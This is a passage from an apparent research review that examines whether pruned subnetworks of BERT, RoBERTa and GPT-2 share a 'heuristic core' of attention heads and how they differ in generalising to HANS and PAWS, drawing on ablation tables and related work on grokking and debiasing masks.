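Bhaskar and colleagues describe subnetwork 5 as generalising to the constituent rule's subcases and subnetwork 8 as generalising to the overlap rule's. Subnetwork 2 doesn't fit this division, because it does well on clauses under "if" but not on clauses under a verb, and the constituent rule covers both. "Generalising" also overstates subnetwork 8's performance, since it gets fewer than half as many swaps right as the full model.

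The effect was smaller on QQP, where the full model gets only 14.8% of the PAWS pairs right, so its accuracy could not fall much further. At 30% sparsity, the 12 subnetworks were within 2 to 3 points of the full model on QQP but still differed on PAWS.

Removing more heads made the subnetworks more alike. At 70% sparsity on MNLI and 60% on QQP, nearly all of them failed on almost every subcase where the shortcuts fail. General damage can't fully explain the results for the 70% subnetworks, because they also did slightly better than the full model on the HANS sentences where the shortcuts give the right answer. They behave as if they follow the shortcuts more strictly than the full model does.

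Between these sparsities, in runs with three seeds, accuracy on HANS and PAWS fell fairly smoothly as sparsity rose, while accuracy on MNLI and QQP fell slowly and varied little between seeds. Bhaskar and colleagues found no subnetwork sparser than 30% that generalised as well as the full model to either HANS or PAWS. This is roughly what one would expect, because the search keeps whatever helps to match the full model on MNLI, and very few MNLI examples need anything better than the shortcuts. Whether a head that matters only on HANS survives is therefore largely up to chance.

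### RoBERTa and GPT-2

RoBERTa copes with HANS far better than BERT, so its subnetworks have more to lose. At 50% sparsity:

| Test | Full RoBERTa | Lowest of 12 | Mean | Highest of 12 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.5% | 84.1% | 84.9% | 85.8% | 0.4 |
| Subject-object swap | 99.4% | 46.0% | 67.4% | 87.0% | 12.2 |
| Prepositional phrase | 93.2% | 52.2% | 69.1% | 86.4% | 8.9 |
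| Clause under "if" | 83.1% | 45.6% | 62.2% | 79.8% | 11.0 |
| Clause under a verb | 72.6% | 42.3% | 60.4% | 75.6% | 9.6 |

The full model gets nearly every swap right, but its best subnetwork misses 13% of them and its worst misses more than half.

GPT-2 small is a harder case, because even the full model fails on almost all of HANS. Among the subcases where the right answer is non-entailment, it scored above 30% only on clauses under "if". Bhaskar and colleagues therefore added two subcases where the right answer is entailment. One uses "since" instead of "if", as in "Since the artist slept, the actor ran", which entails "The artist slept".

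| Subcase | Right answer | Full GPT-2 | 40% sparsity, range (mean) | 60% sparsity, range (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause under "if" | Non-entailment | 47.4% | 17.8–36.3% (26.9%) | 16.8–51.9% (33.9%) |
| Clause under "since" | Entailment | 88.8% | 85.0–98.6% (92.0%) | 57.9–92.0% (79.9%) |
| Relative clause on the object | Entailment | 100% | 96.4–99.7% (98.1%) | 66.3–97.8% (85.3%) |

The subnetworks again vary widely, but the effect of sparsity is partly reversed. Increasing sparsity from 40% to 60% raises mean accuracy on "if" sentences from 26.9% to 33.9%, whereas sparser BERT subnetworks did worse.

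I would be a mistake to read this as better generalisation.

The "if" and "since" sentences have the same form but opposite answers, so the average of the two scores measures how well a model tells them apart. That average is 68% for the full model, 59% at 40% sparsity and 57% at 60%. While the subnetworks get worse at the distinction as sparsity rises, their predictions shift towards entailment at 40% and back towards the other label at 60%. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 learned shortcuts for spotting both contradiction and entailment, which would be consistent with this reversal.

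### Subnetworks that beat the full model

Some subnetworks score higher on a subcase than the model they came from. The best RoBERTa subnetwork gets 75.6% on clauses under a verb, against 72.6% for full RoBERTa. On clauses under "if", the best GPT-2 subnetwork gets 51.9%, against 47.4% for full GPT-2, and the best BERT subnetwork gets 50.2%, against 33.0% for full BERT.

The RoBERTa and GPT-2 gains are weak evidence. With 1,000 sentences per subcase, 3 points is about one and a half standard errors and 4.5 points is about two, and each figure is the best of 12. The GPT-2 subnetwork also comes from the 60% group, which scores well below the full model on MNLI. This subnetwork may just answer "non-entailment" more often.

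BERT's 17-point gain is about eight standard errors. Its 50% subnetworks had accuracy close to the full model's on HANS sentences where entailment is the right answer, so a general tendency to predict "non-entailment" can't explain the gain.

Bhaskar and colleagues write that pruning seems to sacrifice generalisation to varying degrees. This is true when several subcases are taken together, as subnetwork 5 averages 35% on swaps and "if" clauses, compared with 60% for full BERT. But it isn't true for "if" clauses alone, where some of the heads that the mask removed must have been making the full model more likely to give the wrong answer, as in the earlier example of two heads with opposing effects. A subnetwork can therefore score higher than the full model on a subcase, and its success there doesn't show that the full model gets its own right answers in the same way.

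### Near ties or distinct solutions?

The subnetworks may differ only because the full model classifies most HANS sentences by a narrow margin. Removing almost any set of heads would then change many of the answers, and the results would vary widely even if the subnetworks all used the same method.

Dutta and colleagues found that compressing a language model was more likely to change an answer when the margin between the model's top two options was small. Felicio found that compression shifts these margins much as random noise would, pushing near-tied tokens towards a change in which one ranks first about as often as away from it.

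The subnetworks differ on HANS much more than they would if their predictions flipped independently from sentence to sentence. On the 1,000 swap sentences, independent flips would give RoBERTa's subnetworks a standard deviation of at most 1.5 points, but the actual figure is 12.2. On MNLI, independent flips could give up to 0.36 points, close to the actual 0.4, so the variation there looks like random scatter.

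HANS sentences aren't independent, however, because a program wrote them from templates. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, split the variance of a model's accuracy across training runs into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Acc})=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(C_i)+\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(C_i,C_j)$$

$C_i$ is 1 if a run gets example $i$ right and 0 if not, and $N$ is the number of examples. The first sum is what remains if examples flip independently, and the second comes from examples that flip together. For BERT on HANS, the standard deviation was 1.51 points, but independent flips alone would have given 0.10. On MNLI, it was 0.24, and independent flips alone would have given 0.18. By the same reasoning, the accuracy of RoBERTa's subnetworks on swaps varies as much as one would expect if the test had about 15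 unrelated sentences rather than 1,000.

This makes a stronger version of the near-tie explanation plausible again. Suppose the full model favours the right answer by 0.2 on 600 sentences of a subcase and the wrong answer by 0.2 on the other 400. A mask that shifts every margin by 0.3 towards the right answer scores 100%, and one that shifts every margin by 0.3 towards the wrong answer scores 0%. If each seed produces a small random shift for each subcase, subnetworks 5 and 8 could easily each do well on subcases where the other does badly.

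Some results fit this explanation poorly. Full RoBERTa gets 99.4% of swaps right, so few of them can be near ties unless a tiny shift would change its answers across the whole subcase. Heavy random noise should push accuracy towards 50%, but BERT's 70% subnetworks fall close to 0%.

But a consistent error doesn't always reveal a second solution, because damage alone can cause one. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) removed 30% of GPT-2's MLP neurons, chosen by the size of their weights. The model's accuracy on IOI fell from 94.8% to 17.7%, far below chance. All 26 heads of the known circuit were still in place, but the heads that normally copy the right name now attended mostly to the wrong one. With 70% of the neurons removed, accuracy rose again to 42.2%. These pruned models are much less accurate than the original,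 so they aren't a direct parallel to the BERT subnetworks.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found evidence for distinct solutions among separately fine-tuned BERTs. When they moved the weights in a straight line from one model to another, a rise in the error along the way revealed the two loss basins mentioned earlier. On QQP, models near the centre of a basin settled more firmly in it with further training. On MNLI, models that did well on constituent sentences tended to lie in the same basin as models that follow the overlap shortcut. Subnetworks 5 and 8 show the same trade-off, although two subnetworks out of 12 could show it by chance.

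One could run a similar test on masks by gradually moving every gate from its value in subnetwork 5 to that in subnetwork 8. A marked drop in MNLI accuracy halfway would suggest that each subnetwork's heads work only together. Bhaskar and colleagues don't report such a test, or the full model's margins on HANS. If near ties explain the differences, subnetworks should disagree mainly on sentences where the full model's margin is small, and random masks that match the model on MNLI should vary just as widely on HANS. If the solutions are distinct, a subnetwork's strengths should carry over to new templates for the same construction. Such a difference might be visible even without HANS. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* reports that comparing hidden vectors on MNLI sentences alone separates BERTs that follow the overlap shortcut from those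 that partly avoid it, mostly in the later layers.

The published RoBERTa figures are evidence against a small number of sharply distinct solutions. Twelve draws from a bell curve typically span about 3.3 standard deviations, whereas two tight groups of six would span about 2. The subnetworks span between 3.1 and 3.8 standard deviations on the four HANS subcases, and a lone outlier isn't responsible, because each mean lies within 2 points of the middle of its range. Given this spread and the smooth decline as sparsity rises, it looks more like the subnetworks keep different shares of many small contributions than like each one uses one of a few complete methods.

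### Simplified models that fail in a similar way

A simplified model can match the original on familiar data but differ from it on other data, even without varying the random seed. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small two-layer transformers to close brackets in the right order, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. The models were perfect on familiar bracket patterns, nearly perfect on new patterns, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting than they had seen in training.

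Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second attention layer. An attention head compares vectors called queries and keys to determine which tokens to draw information from, and they kept only the few directions along which these vectors varied most on training data. When they kept four of the 32 directions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns, which the original handled almost perfectly, the two models' predictions often differed. With eight directions, the simplified model still failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeded.

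Another simplification, which didn't depend on any data, had the opposite effect. When the head could attend only to its highest-scoring position, the model matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. So simplifying a model can make it look worse or better at generalising than it is, depending on the method.

They found a similar gap in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified heads matched the original less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but deeper nesting in Java did not make the match worse. For words that had appeared earlier in a function, simplifying one head lowered agreement with the original to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages.

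A likely reason is that a feature can matter for generalisation and still account for little of the variation on familiar data. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows this in a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. Keeping only the two strongest directions in its hidden vectors left accuracy perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one, which recovered only when four or more directions were kept. A mask search on MNLI could discard heads in a similar way. But these simplifications give one result per model and setting, so they help explain why BERT's subnetworks lose accuracy on HANS, but not why 12 of them lose it in different places.

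### Evidence from larger models

No published study seems to have repeated the 12-seed experiment on a larger model. Bhaskar and colleagues urge caution about applying their results to models with 7 billion weights or more. Later work covers parts of the question.

*On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (2023) describes the nearest equivalent, in which LLaMA-7B was pruned ten times, each time guided by a different random sample of text from the same source. Accuracy ranged from 52.7% to 61.7% on RTE, an entailment task like MNLI, and from 66.4% to 73.0% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. So the random choice of pruning data can affect accuracy in a model of this size. However, RTE has few test examples, the pruning method also adjusts the remaining weights, and the ten models weren't first matched for accuracy on a familiar task.

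Other methods give more consistent results. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, five mask searches on Llama-3.2-1B with different seeds kept very similar sets of heads for IOI, but the comparison did not test them on unfamiliar data. *GPrune-LLM* (Liu, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) ranked neurons by importance, as many pruning methods do. The ranking hardly changed with a new sample from the same text collection (a correlation of 0.98), but switching from Wikipedia articles to the Penn Treebank, another standard collection, lowered the correlation to 0.62. For methods like this, the choice of text probably matters more than the random seed.

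Subnetworks with stable accuracy on a familiar task can still differ on unfamiliar data. *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) reports that the choice of text made little difference to pruned models' accuracy on QQP. BERT's subnetworks were also stable on QQP, but they differed on PAWS.

*SliMOO* (2026) tests layer masks for Llama-3.1-70B on unfamiliar benchmarks. With a third of the attention and MLP layers removed, a rival search method's mask scored higher than SliMOO's on mathematics, which both searches had used (28.3 against 27.3). On two benchmarks that neither search had used, SliMOO's mask beat the best rival, but by less than a point, so this is at most a weak version of what happened with BERT.

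Large pruned models fail most clearly when the form of the question changes. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes pruned models that can still pick the right answer from a list but can't produce it when asked directly, although smaller Qwen models more often lost the ability to recognise it too. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) finds that pruned models hold up on tasks that don't require writing text and often fail on those that do. Both papers compare pruned models with their originals, so they show that a familiar test can hide a loss of ability. No one has yet tested whether several equally accurate subnetworks of one large model would lose different abilities.

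## Are these subnetworks rivals, or do they build on a shared core?

Bhaskar and colleagues argue that BERT's subnetworks all share a few heads, and that BERT generalises by adding heads that use the shared heads' output. They tested a competing explanation on BERT, in which the subnetworks differ on HANS because fine-tuning left several complete solutions in one set of weights, each in its own group of heads. Research on small networks supports a similar picture, in which separate solutions compete until one takes over.

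### Rival subnetworks in a small network

The idea that subnetworks compete comes from work on grokking, in which a network first gets all its training examples right while doing badly on new ones, then, after much more training, suddenly gets the new ones right too. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, produced grokking with a simple task. The input is a list of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them. The network has one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and must learn from 1,000 examples which three numbers matter.

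At each stage of training, Merrill and colleagues removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights and recorded how few they could keep without changing any prediction. When accuracy on new examples jumped, this number fell by orders of magnitude. It ended at 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 in five runs. These are plausible sizes for a real solution, because three numbers have eight possible combinations and eight neurons can detect one each. Merrill and colleagues also show how to do it with six. (Four would be enough, but no run found that solution.)

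Until shortly before the jump, the neurons in the final subnetwork had weights about as large as those of the other neurons. Then their weights grew quickly while most of the others shrank. After the jump, these few neurons could reproduce the full network's answers on their own, while the remaining neurons reproduced them less well than before. Merrill and colleagues conclude that a dense subnetwork and a largely separate sparse one compete, and that grokking happens when the sparse one comes to dominate the network's predictions.

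*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains why training favours the general solution over memorisation. Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Memorising more examples requires larger weights, while a general rule needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. With enough data, the rule can give equally confident answers with smaller weights, so training strengthens it and weakens memorisation. This theory implies that a network that has grokked should return to memorising if training continues on a much smaller dataset, and that the two solutions may stay mixed near some critical dataset size. Varma and colleagues observed both, including a mixed case with 83% test accuracy.

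The argument doesn't carry over easily to MNLI. Unlike a list of memorised examples, a shortcut incurs the same weight-decay penalty for 1,000 sentence pairs as for 393,000, apart from what the exceptions add. Only 261 training pairs contradict the overlap rule, so weight decay puts much less pressure on BERT to replace the shortcut.

Bhaskar and colleagues took two predictions from work on grokking. The first is that subnetworks that behave differently should consist of different parts, and the second is that the model's effective size should fall when it begins to generalise.

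### Nine heads in every subnetwork

The 12 MNLI subnetworks at 50% sparsity and the 12 at 70% all contain the same nine attention heads. A random mask at 70% sparsity keeps any given head with a probability of 0.3, and 12 independent masks all keep it with a probability of $0.3^{12}$. The expected number of heads that all 12 would share is therefore

$$144\times 0.3^{12}\approx 144\times 0.00000053\approx 0.000077$$

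The correct figure is even lower, because the search never removed an MLP layer. Each subnetwork keeps 30% of the 156 parts, or about 47, of which 12 are MLP layers and about 35 are heads. The expected number of heads shared by all 12 subnetworks therefore drops to about 0.000006.

Heads that were common in the 70% subnetworks were also common in the 50% ones, with a rank correlation of 0.82. The result was similar for the QQP model, where the same eight heads appeared in every subnetwork and the correlation was 0.74.

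Some overlap was unavoidable, since only four sets of 35 heads fit into 144 without sharing any. But nine heads appear in every subnetwork, which couldn't happen if the subnetworks belonged to two families with no heads in common. This rules out the simplest version of rivalry, at least among the subnetworks this search returns.

The nine shared heads don't show that the subnetworks are mostly alike. They make up about a quarter of the heads in a subnetwork at 70% sparsity and a seventh at 50%, so the remaining heads could still differ considerably. Sharing more heads than expected by chance is also weak evidence of similarity, since any search that reliably finds useful heads will easily produce that result.

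### Effective size during fine-tuning

BERT's accuracy on MNLI levels off early in fine-tuning, but its accuracy on HANS starts to rise much later. Bhaskar and colleagues measured the model's effective size, meaning the size of its smallest faithful subnetwork, at different points in training. They tried sparsities in steps of 5%, with three seeds for each. The effective size barely changed when measured on MNLI, but on HANS it rose steeply as BERT began to generalise, whereas grokking networks shrink. RoBERTa's effective size rose too. The subnetworks from the last checkpoint before BERT began to generalise already contained the nine shared heads.

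The rise in effective size is weaker evidence against rivalry than it may seem. In the network that Merrill and colleagues studied, the solution that fails on new examples is large, so replacing it reduces the network's effective size. In BERT, the solution that fails is a small shortcut. Suppose the shortcut needs 20 heads and a completely separate grammatical solution needs 60. Switching from one to the other would raise the effective size from 20 heads to 60, but so would keeping the 20 shortcut heads and adding 40 more. Because the effective size is the same in both cases, distinguishing them requires checking which heads the solutions share.

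The measured effective size also depends on the method. While BERT still fails on HANS, any subnetwork that fails equally badly counts as faithful, so the effective size is bound to be small at first. Later, the search might miss a small subnetwork that does well on HANS, because it rewards only a match on MNLI.

Measuring size by accuracy can mislead even in a grokking network. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) simplified weight matrices by keeping only their strongest directions. One small network needed about 110 of 128 directions to keep its accuracy early in training, but only 65 later. The number fell because the right answer's lead over the alternatives grew, so the outputs could change more before the network made mistakes. Keeping the later network's outputs within 10% of their original values still took about 122 directions. If BERT's lead is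 narrow on many HANS sentences, the same effect would make its effective size look large there.

Compactness doesn't seem to make a network generalise either. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformer, the steepest compression came about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%, and forcing weight matrices to be simple from the start didn't speed up grokking. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) reports that sparsity alone doesn't distinguish transformers that memorise from those that generalise.

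### What the nine heads do

Bhaskar and colleagues call the nine heads BERT's heuristic core. Four of them attend mainly between words that occur in both the premise and the hypothesis. Other heads in the lower layers attend to the previous or next token. Those in the higher layers are harder to characterise but often attend to the token that separates the two sentences.

On this account, fine-tuning first produces heads that detect simple features such as repeated words, and BERT later learns to use those features in a better solution. For example, both the overlap rule and a grammatical solution need to match words between the premise "The doctor advised the president" and the hypothesis "The president advised the doctor". The overlap rule only checks that each word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. A grammatical solution has to match the two occurrences of "doctor" before it can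 detect that the doctor gives advice in the premise and receives it in the hypothesis.

To test this, Bhaskar and colleagues used mean ablation to remove core heads from the full model. The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the nine core heads: the three whose removal lowers accuracy most on swaps and the two whose removal lowers it most on MNLI. Layers and heads are numbered from zero.

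| What they removed | MNLI | Subject-object swap | Prepositional phrase | Clause under "if" | Clause under a verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
| One head outside the core, on average | 83.2 | 86.2 | 73.1 | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| Layer 2, head 5 | 83.4 | 70.3 | 58.6 | 28.5 | 23.6 |
| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5 | 68.6 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 23.0 |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 21.2 | 12.7 |
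| Layer 8, head 11 | 81.0 | 88.3 | 76.5 | 37.6 | 34.1 |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| The heads from layers 2, 3 and 4 above, together | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 20.1 | 4.7 |

Removing head 0 in layer 4 lowers accuracy on swaps by 41 points and barely changes accuracy on MNLI. Removing all three early heads cuts accuracy on swaps from 86.7% to 3.6%, while accuracy on MNLI falls by only 2.9 points. Every subnetwork that follows the shortcuts contains these heads, yet the full model needs them to avoid following the shortcuts.

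The two late heads behave differently from the others. Removing either one lowers MNLI accuracy by about 2 points but raises accuracy on clauses under "if", by 8 points for layer 10, head 10. Some heads in the core seem to support the grammatical answers while others make them slightly less likely, so the core isn't a single mechanism.

The comparison with heads outside the core is also incomplete, because Bhaskar and colleagues give only the average effect for these 135 heads, and an average near zero could hide a few with large effects in either direction. The account implies that some of these heads matter on HANS because they turn matched words into grammatical judgements, but the paper doesn't identify which ones.

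### Do other heads build on the core?

Bhaskar and colleagues say that removing the three early heads together does more damage than their separate effects would suggest, and infer that heads outside the core depend on them. The joint loss is larger than the sum of the separate losses in only two of the four subcases, swaps (83.1 points against 75.8) and, narrowly, prepositional phrases (62.4 against 59.9). On clauses under "if", the joint loss is 12.9 points, well below the sum of 21.1. On clauses under a verb, the separate losses add up to 40.9 points, and the joint loss could not exceed that because BERT could lose at most 33.4.

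Extra damage of this kind wouldn't prove dependence anyway. Suppose the right answer leads by 2 on every sentence, and each of three heads independently contributes 1 to that lead. Removing any one head leaves a lead of 1 and doesn't reduce accuracy. Removing all three puts the right answer behind by 1, and accuracy falls to zero. Accuracy drops far more than the three separate removals would predict, even though no head uses another's output.

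BERT's design is better evidence that later heads use what the word-matching heads produce. When BERT classifies a sentence pair, its output layer reads only the vector of a special token at the start of the input. A head that attends from "doctor" to "doctor" writes its result at one of those words, so a later head has to carry that information to the start before it can affect the answer. But this is also true when BERT follows the shortcut, so it doesn't show that generalisation added new heads on top of old ones. Ablating single edges from the core to later heads, on sentences where the shortcut fails, would test this more directly.

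### Why deleting the shallow heads does not help

Removing the core's three most influential early heads makes BERT less robust. If the core contained only shortcuts, removing those heads should have made BERT more robust. The damaged model's 3.6% accuracy on swaps means that it answers "entailment" on over 96% of them. It follows the overlap rule even more consistently than before, so the rule can't depend on those three heads. They look more like the part of BERT that suppresses the shortcut, so "heuristic" is a questionable name for them.

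Deleting heads can work when the shortcut uses information that the task doesn't need, such as an actor's name in a film review. A model comparing two sentences, by contrast, needs to know which words they share. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) describes a film review classifier that had learned to associate certain actors' names with good or bad reviews. It was only 31.6% accurate on negative reviews that contained a name associated with good ones. Removing the heads that responded most to the names raised this to 61.8%, and accuracy on the original reviews changed by less than one percentage point.

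Even a shortcut based on names can be hard to remove. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) reports that a 448-head model often kept following names after they had been swapped. Removing the 20 heads with the largest effect lowered the rate of this behavior only from 75% to 65%, and no single head was responsible.

The effect also depends on what the rest of the model has learned. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers to say whether the sum of five numbers is odd or even, using data in which the first number alone usually gave the right answer. In models stuck on that shortcut, switching off attention raised accuracy by 42 points on examples where the shortcut always fails. Those models had scored close to zero, so the ablation broke the shortcut but left them roughly guessing. In larger models, most of which had learned the real rule, the same ablation broke that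 solution and lowered accuracy by 28 points, though the effect varied widely between runs.

Other kinds of deletion can still help. In *Debiasing Masks*, Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) trained a mask over individual weights specifically to discourage shortcuts, and it raised a frozen BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.0% to 68.7%.

### Are the shared heads just what MNLI needs?

Since the search rewarded only a match with BERT's outputs on MNLI, any head that matters a lot for those outputs should survive in every run, whatever its effect on HANS. This would explain why the subnetworks share nine heads, and why those heads were there before BERT began to generalise, since its MNLI accuracy had already levelled off by then. We therefore can't infer much from either finding about how BERT generalises.

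The ablations are harder to explain by HANS simply being more fragile than MNLI. Removing layer 8, head 11 hurts MNLI performance more than removing any other core head, yet it slightly improves all four HANS scores. If fragility were the reason, removing the heads that matter most for MNLI should also hurt HANS the most. The damage to HANS from removing the early heads is specific to those heads, and it is the best evidence that they contribute to generalisation.

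They might still do something more general than comparing sentences. Five of the nine heads are also in the QQP model's core, including layer 4, head 0. Removing this head cuts the QQP model's accuracy on PAWS from 14.8% to 3.3%. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that BERT may already have had word-matching heads before fine-tuning. That is plausible, but both tasks involve comparing two sentences, so we can't tell from the overlap whether the shared heads match words or do something that almost any task would need.

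In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used EAP-IG and a related method to find circuits of heads and MLP layers for six tasks in models with 2 to 4 billion weights. With EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, most of the parts the circuits shared were MLP layers, and the few shared heads had general-purpose roles.

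Subnetworks often share parts at this level. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) finds largely overlapping heads behind three forms of sycophancy, and *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) finds a common component in the heads that searches return for different relations between words. A shared part can also have a specific function. In the Pythia circuits, Makou and colleagues found that the common edges carry the copying mechanism. For BERT, a useful control would be to run the same search on a version fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of single sentences. If the search also kept layer 4, head 0 there, "word matching" would poorly describe that head's function.

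The attention patterns can't settle this, because they show where a head takes information from but not what it passes on or whether later parts of the model use it. A head that attends from one "doctor" to the other might pass on the fact that the word repeats, or copy information about the word's role in the sentence. The overlap shortcut requires only the repetition, while a grammatical solution also requires the role.

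The masks also can't separate groups of neurons within an MLP layer, because they keep or remove each layer as a whole. Every subnetwork contains all 12 MLP layers. Merrill and colleagues found their rival subnetworks among single neurons in a hidden layer, and the closest equivalent in BERT would be groups of MLP neurons. BERT could therefore contain rival solutions of the kind they describe without this search revealing them.

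### Rival rules in a model trained from scratch

A different search did find rival subnetworks. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. The training questions fit both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and a rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary. For "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", only the main-clause rule gives a grammatical question, which begins with "Does" rather than "Doesn't".

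Ahuja and colleagues froze a partly trained model with 48 heads and learned masks over the heads with three different objectives. The table shows how often each subnetwork chose the right first word on sentences where the two rules disagree.

| What the search rewarded | Accuracy where the rules disagree |
|---|---|
| Full model, no mask | 30% |
| Right answers on training data | 23% |
| Right answers on 100 sentences where the rules disagree | 100% |
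| Right answers on training data, wrong ones on those 100 sentences | 0% |

Subnetworks for both rules appeared early in training and remained available, even as the full model came closer to the main-clause rule. The masks probably didn't create these subnetworks, because a mask over 48 heads can record only 48 bits and the same searches failed on random networks. In a more telling control, Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 training examples that fit only the main-clause rule, then found no subnetwork for the first-auxiliary rule with any of 128 combinations of search settings.

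However, two rules can coexist without using separate heads, and the accuracies don't show how much the two subnetworks overlap. The search that rewarded only performance on training data, which is the most similar to the BERT search, also gave no sign of a subnetwork that always follows the main-clause rule. Because the BERT search never used HANS, its failure to find a compact subnetwork that generalises as well as the full model is weak evidence that none exists.

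Subnetworks can also compete while sharing components. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to label images of handwritten characters. The model first relied on labelled examples in its input, and later mainly on labels it had memorised in training, choosing whichever of them appeared in the input. The second-layer heads copied a label to the output under both strategies and barely changed during the switch, while the first-layer heads stopped attending to the previous token and attended to their own position instead. Putting the final second layer into earlier versions of the model hardly changed their behaviour. A search for subnetworks could correctly identify these second-layer heads as shared, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that the strategies didn't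 compete.

### Which conclusions survive

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the full heuristic-core account. The MNLI-fitted subnetworks of BERT share some heads, and at least three of these are necessary for most of what the full model gets right on swaps and prepositional phrases, so deleting them makes BERT less robust. It is still a reasonable guess that BERT learned shallow features first and then added heads that use them, but no one has traced the connections this would require.

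The RoBERTa results also support the narrower claim, though the effects are smaller. The RoBERTa subnetworks share 11 heads. Removing the most influential of these heads lowers accuracy from 99.4% to 89.8% on swaps and from 93.2% to 73.9% on prepositional phrases, but does not lower accuracy on MNLI.

GPT-2 fits less well. Twelve heads occur in all its subnetworks, but removing them one at a time has mixed effects on the two subcases with the same form and opposite answers:

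| Head removed from GPT-2 | Clause under "if" | Clause under "since" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 88.8% | 68.1% |
| Layer 1, head 0 | 34.5% | 92.4% | 63.5% |
| Layer 4, head 9 | 34.5% | 91.9% | 63.2% |
| Layer 4, head 11 | 54.5% | 88.4% | 71.5% |
| Layer 5, head 5 | 57.6% | 85.1% | 71.4% |

Each effect is partly a shift towards one label, as also happened when the whole model was pruned more heavily. The averages suggest that the first two heads in the table help GPT-2 tell "if" from "since" and that the last two slightly hinder it. Deleting a shared head can therefore bring a small improvement, here about 3 points, with a loss of about 1 point on MNLI. A head's presence in every subnetwork doesn't show whether the full model would generalise better or worse without it.

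## Can a search be steered towards subnetworks that generalise better?

The search that produced the 12 BERT subnetworks did not favour good performance on HANS. Other searches were designed to find subnetworks that generalise better, and several have succeeded. What their success shows about the model depends on whether the weights changed and whether the search used OOD examples or knowledge of the shortcut.

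### A digit reader in a colour-biased network

Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, were early to claim that biased networks contain unbiased subnetworks. They trained an image classifier on coloured handwritten digits whose colour usually indicated the digit, so the classifier could rely on colour instead of shape. They then learned a mask over the trained network with the Gumbel-sigmoid trick and found a subnetwork that recognised the digits even when colour no longer indicated the digit.

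Although the weights stayed fixed, the search used data distributed like the OOD test set, so the result is weaker evidence about the biased network than it first appears. Zhou and colleagues found masks that let even networks with random weights classify handwritten digits, so this mask might have worked even if the biased network had learned nothing about digit shapes.

Still, removing parts can help if they rely on features that mislead the model on unfamiliar data. Suppose a classifier adds up ten features, each +1 or −1, and answers with the sign of the total. One feature always matches the right answer. The other nine each match it 95% of the time in familiar data, but only 10% of the time in unfamiliar data. The nine features rarely fail together in familiar data, so the full classifier gets practically all familiar examples right, but it gets almost all unfamiliar ones wrong. A mask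 that keeps only the reliable feature gets both kinds right. Zhang and colleagues state a result of this kind for sparse linear classifiers.

Their practical method, Modular Risk Minimization, trains the full network, searches it for a subnetwork, resets the subnetwork's weights to their starting values and retrains them. Only an "oracle" version uses extra information about the test domain in the search. Because the method retrains the weights, a good result shows only that the subnetwork trains well, as with lottery tickets.

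*Training Debiased Subnetworks With Contrastive Weight Pruning* (Park, 2023) describes a search that doesn't require knowing the type of bias. It identifies training examples that seem to conflict with the bias and gives them more weight. On coloured digits, where 99.5% of the training examples fitted the bias, the method scored 93.4% on unbiased test data, compared with 86.7% for the next best method. The other 0.5% are essential, because without them nothing in the training data would favour shape over colour.

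### Steering a search inside BERT

Liu, Meng and colleagues, in *A Win-win Deal* (2022), looked for subnetworks of BERT that are both sparse and robust. They obtained them in three ways:

- They fine-tuned BERT on a task and then learned a mask without changing the weights.
- They learned a mask in the same way, reset the weights to their pretrained values and fine-tuned the subnetwork.
- They learned a mask over pretrained BERT and did no fine-tuning at all.

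They also tried removing the smallest weights in rounds, with more training in between, but this generally did slightly worse than learning the masks. All the masks applied to individual weights, about 84 million of them, and each result is an average of four runs. Besides MNLI with HANS and QQP with PAWS, they used FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which a model can often guess the verdict from the claim without reading the evidence.

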